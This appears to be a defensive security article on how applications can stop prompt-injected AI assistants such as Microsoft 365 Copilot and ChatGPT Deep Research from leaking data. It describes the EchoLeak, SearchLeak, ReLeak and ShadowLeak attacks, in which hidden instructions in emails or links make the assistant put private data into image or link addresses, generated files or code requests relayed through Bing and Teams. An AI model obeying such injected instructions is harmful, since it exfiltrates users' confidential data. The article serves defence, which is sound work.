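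Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the preview with a message from Google. Copilot could no longer find the message, although it was still in the inbox. The control covers emails that arrived before an administrator switched it on, and a company can limit it to selected people, such as executives. It treats any domain outside the company's list as external, so it can also stop Copilot from processing email from other parts of the same corporate group.

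## How to display model output without leaking data

An application can safely display an answer that the model wrote on an attacker's instructions, as long as nothing in the answer can reach the attacker. Most of the defences below apply to the answer, from when the model writes it to when the browser loads its images, but one applies earlier, to what the model reads.

### Checking where every link leads

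All four links in the earlier example had the same destination, so the dependable time to check is after a parser has worked the destinations out. The application would then:

1. Parse the complete answer with the same library and settings as the renderer.
2. Split each address into its parts with a URL parser, and compare the host (the part that names the server) with an allowlist.
3. Replace a refused link with its visible text, and a refused image with its description.
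4. Build the page from this checked result and discard the original text.

The last step can fail if the renderer parses the original text again with a different library, because the two programs may again interpret it differently. A filter that compares only the opening characters of a URL can also approve the wrong host. If a company approves `https://intranet.example`, such a filter would also approve `https://intranet.example.com`, which belongs to whoever owns example.com.

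This check would have stopped EchoLeak's clickable link. It might not have stopped the image, because the image's address pointed to Teams, and an allowlist that included every Microsoft domain would have let it through.

Reddy and Gujral recommend following redirects to their end before showing a link. This needs care, because a filter that follows a redirect to the attacker's server sends the data there itself. Link previews carry the same risk. Rehberger lists Slack, Discord and Teams among the apps that automatically connect to a linked page to preview it, so a chatbot that posts an unchecked link in one of them can leak data before anyone clicks.

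A strict allowlist blocks links to most of the web. A milder rule would keep an outside link if its complete address already appeared in the material the assistant retrieved, because an address that existed before the user asked the question cannot contain the assistant's answer.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how ChatGPT applies a similar idea to the whole public web to guard against data leaking through addresses. According to Gend's *AI agent link safety*, a summary of that post, OpenAI thought a list of trusted sites was not enough, partly because those sites can redirect elsewhere. ChatGPT instead loads an address automatically only if that exact address is in an index of public pages, which OpenAI keeps separate from users' conversations. An address with "blue-teapot" newly added would not be in that index, so ChatGPT may warn that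 the link could include information from the conversation, and let the user copy it or open it anyway.

Under both rules, the model can still leak a little information through its choice among existing addresses. OpenAI's version also produces warnings for harmless pages that aren't in any index, such as a document shared by private link. Gend's objection to allowlists, that users learn to ignore the friction, applies to those warnings too.

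Every app that displays the model's answers needs the same protection. Rehberger found that OpenAI's macOS app, released in 2024, lacked the company's earlier image check, and the mobile apps had previously had the same gap. Checking on the server avoids this, provided the server sends each app the checked result and the apps do not parse the Markdown again by their own rules.

### Dropping images and unneeded syntax

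If the application dropped all outside images, an attacker would need the user to click a link to get the data. Outside images are usually less useful than links in a workplace assistant. Users would lose product photos and charts from other websites, but the application could still show images from its own storage.

Reddy and Gujral also suggest accepting only a safe subset of Markdown, with no raw HTML. A developer could also switch off reference definitions, so that `[Project notes][ref]` would appear as ordinary text. Little would be lost, because the model can write an inline link instead. The setting has to apply to the renderer, though. If only the filter ignored reference links, the renderer would still turn them into working links that the filter had missed, which is the fault EchoLeak exploited.

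The strictest version would not let the model write addresses. The model would cite a source by number, and the application would insert the link from its own record of what it had retrieved. An injected instruction could then not add anything to an address. But the assistant also could not link to a useful page that its search had missed.

A list of forbidden elements is a weak way to restrict syntax. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a Copilot HTML preview that removed image tags but could still load background images through style sheets. A list of permitted elements would have excluded style sheets unless someone had decided to allow them.

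### Checking an answer while the model is still writing it

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search in which the safeguard worked but ran too late. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft page with a search query in its address. Copilot treated the query as instructions, searched the victim's mailbox, and wrote an HTML image whose address contained the title of an email.

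Microsoft tried to prevent this by having Copilot wrap its output in a code block, where browsers display HTML as text. But Copilot shows its answers as the model writes them, and it added the code block only after the model had finished. By then, the browser had already requested the image.

Varonis concludes that an application has to sanitise output when rendering it. The simplest way is to hold back the whole answer until it has passed the check, but users then look at an empty screen for longer. It is probably better to stream the answer as plain text and add the links and images at the end. People can start reading immediately, and a reference definition in the last line is not a problem because nothing is clickable before it arrives.

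Releasing the answer one paragraph at a time would make links work sooner, but the application would have to repeat the check whenever a later link definition turned earlier words into a link. If the renderer makes bare addresses clickable, a filter could also approve an unfinished address, such as `https://intranet.example` just before the model adds `.com`.

Good timing doesn't improve a poor filter. Copilot's redaction in EchoLeak would have missed reference-style links however early it ran.

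The Hacker News reports that SearchLeak was a proof of concept, not an observed attack. Microsoft rated it critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Customers could only watch for suspicious search links and reduce how much data Copilot indexed, because they could not repair the parts that failed.

### Keeping relays out of the Content Security Policy

SearchLeak's image still had to get past Copilot's CSP. Its URL pointed to Bing, which the CSP allowed, and Bing's image search then used Microsoft's servers to fetch the attacker's URL. EchoLeak used the Teams proxy in the same way. Varonis advises defenders to treat any allowed domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for leaking data.

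The same weakness appeared again within months. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three zero-click attacks on Copilot that Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs, disclosed on 3 December 2026. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. In one, Copilot put confidential data in the address of a Markdown image, and Bing passed the data on. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, compares this route to SearchLeak's, which required a click.

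Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by the time Varonis published its findings on 15 June. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Cato reported its three attacks between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the Bing route on 15 November. Microsoft therefore seems to have fixed SearchLeak without stopping attackers from using Bing as a relay. It may have closed one Bing feature and left another open.

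The narrowest useful policy for images is short:

`Content-Security-Policy: img-src 'self'`

A Content Security Policy can restrict a page to loading images from its own site. Developers can allow other hosts if needed, after checking that none of them fetches outside addresses or lets outsiders read its logs. The policy can also limit access to a single folder on a host, but browsers ignore the folder restriction after a redirect.

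The application can copy the outside images it needs to its own site. It must not fetch images from whatever address the model writes, because its server could then send private data to an attacker in the request. Reddy and Gujral propose a media proxy that accepts only addresses with a valid, unexpired signature. This is sound if the application signs only addresses it chose itself.

A narrow CSP can break profile pictures, icons and previews from other services, which is a major drawback for a product as spread out as Microsoft 365. It also doesn't cover clicks on links, or apps that render answers without a browser. Rehberger notes that image leaks often occur in mobile and desktop apps as well as on websites.

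### Leaks outside the displayed answer

In Cato's second attack, Copilot wrote the data into a link inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file and saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's servers later processed the file in the background and fetched the link. Antipov reports that in tests the fetch happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. The third attack sent data directly from Copilot's code interpreter, a sandbox that should have had no network access.

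According to Faisal, Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September and the handling of generated files on 11 November. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* gives the same overall period for the fixes and reports no known thefts.

A filter on the chat window could not have stopped either attack. Copilot could run the same destination check on generated files before saving them, but some legitimate reports would then lose their links to outside websites. Another fix would be to stop the background service from fetching links in these files.

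ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT, worked without a file or a displayed answer. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email with hidden instructions for Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web and writes reports. If the user had connected the agent to Gmail, it read the email and sent data from the inbox to the attacker. The request came from OpenAI's own servers, so neither a CSP in the user's browser nor the employer's network monitoring could detect or block it. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), the flaw was reported to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and patched in early August.

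An agent's requests therefore need the same scrutiny as the links it displays. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a safeguard for cases where an injection has already worked. Safe Url looks for requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI applies Safe Url to searches and page visits in Deep Research, and to page visits in its Atlas browser.

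Showing the actual data is better than a general warning, because an employee can recognise a salary figure that doesn't belong in a web address. Encoded data would be harder to recognise, and an agent that visits fifty pages could ask for many confirmations.

### Keeping outside text away from private data

An application can also keep the attacker's text and private data out of the same prompt. Reddy and Gujral propose sorting sources into levels of trust and answering each question from one level only. Copilot would use internal sources by default and read outside email only when the user explicitly asked for it. An employee could still ask Copilot to summarize a client's message, but Copilot would not open the company's budget files while writing the summary.

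This defence does not depend on knowing how data might leave, so it would have helped against all three ReLeak attacks. It would not have stopped SearchLeak, whose instructions arrived in a link and were taken for the user's own query. It also needs accurate records of where text came from. A client's document becomes an internal file when an employee saves it to SharePoint, and a message from a colleague's stolen account looks internal.

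This restriction makes Copilot much less useful because people often want answers that combine external email with internal data. For example, a salesperson who asks whether a customer's request fits the agreed discount needs an answer that draws on both the customer's email and the internal price list. Microsoft's setting that excludes external email altogether is even stricter.

A compromise would let outside text and private data mix but then restrict how data could leave. Once outside text entered the context, the application would show answers in plain text, without images or outside links, and refuse to run code or save files until the user started a new conversation.

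### Reddy and Gujral's table of defences

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences in a table, using ticks and crosses to show whether each one works against each of six parts of an EchoLeak-style attack. They call the table theoretical in its caption, but write in the text that ticks show full coverage "in our tests". They ran no experiments, so the ticks and crosses are their judgements.

Some of the table's marks contradict the paper's text. The table lists an output gate, which checks an answer before display, as failing against images that load automatically, but the gate the paper describes can drop images. The row for keeping external sources out by default has a cross under zero-click theft, but according to the text, EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects.

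The ticks for allowlists and strict CSPs against the proxy are conditional, since Copilot's own CSP permitted the proxy.

Real attacks test these defences better than abstract steps do. The verdicts below are inferences from the published descriptions, on the assumption that each defence works as intended.

| Defence | EchoLeak's image | SearchLeak | ReLeak through Bing | ReLeak through files or code | ShadowLeak |
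|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination check with no relays on the allowlist | Stops it | Stops it if it runs before display | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| No outside images | Stops it | Stops it if it runs before display | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| CSP with no relays | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| No outside email alongside private data | Stops it | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

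The second and third defences would not stop an attacker from trying a clickable link. No single defence covers every case, but the one in the last row does when combined with any of the others.

### Detecting injections or closing the exits

Researchers disagree about whether to put more effort into detecting injections or making them harmless. Cato sells security products for AI applications and agents, so it has a commercial interest in detection.

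ReLeak is a good argument for that side. According to Faisal, Cato traces all three attacks to Copilot's inability to reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and says that Microsoft's injection filter blocked none of them. A filter that had caught the email would have stopped all three attacks, whereas blocking the routes by which data left took three repairs over two months. Detection also helps against attacks that don't leak data. Rehberger showed that text hidden in a Google document could make Google's AI features display a scam message with a phone number to call, and a link filter would not block a phone number.

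Blocking the routes by which data can leave is important because filters miss attacks. Microsoft's classifier missed Aim Labs' email in January 2025 and Cato's emails in the summer of 2026. Willison's lethal trifecta is dangerous however the attacker words the email. Rehberger argues that because injection has no deterministic fix, developers should document the security guarantees that their applications can make. An outsider can test a guarantee such as "This page loads images only from our own server", whereas a detection rate covers only the attacks that someone has tried.

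Automation makes the detector's job harder. Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents, under human direction, to write test attacks, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can do the same. Automation can also help defenders. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for weaknesses so that OpenAI can patch them first. OpenAI also has Safe Url for the injections that get through.

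Blocking the routes by which data can leave deserves priority, because checking a request's destination works equally well however cleverly the malicious email is written. But developers have to know every route. Microsoft had a published warning about Bing in June and still had to fix a Bing route in November. Sending every outgoing request through one checkpoint would require less foresight, because a new feature couldn't send data outside until someone allowed it. This is harder for Microsoft than for a small developer, because Bing and OneDrive fetch URLs for many other products, and the engineers who build Copilot may not control those services.
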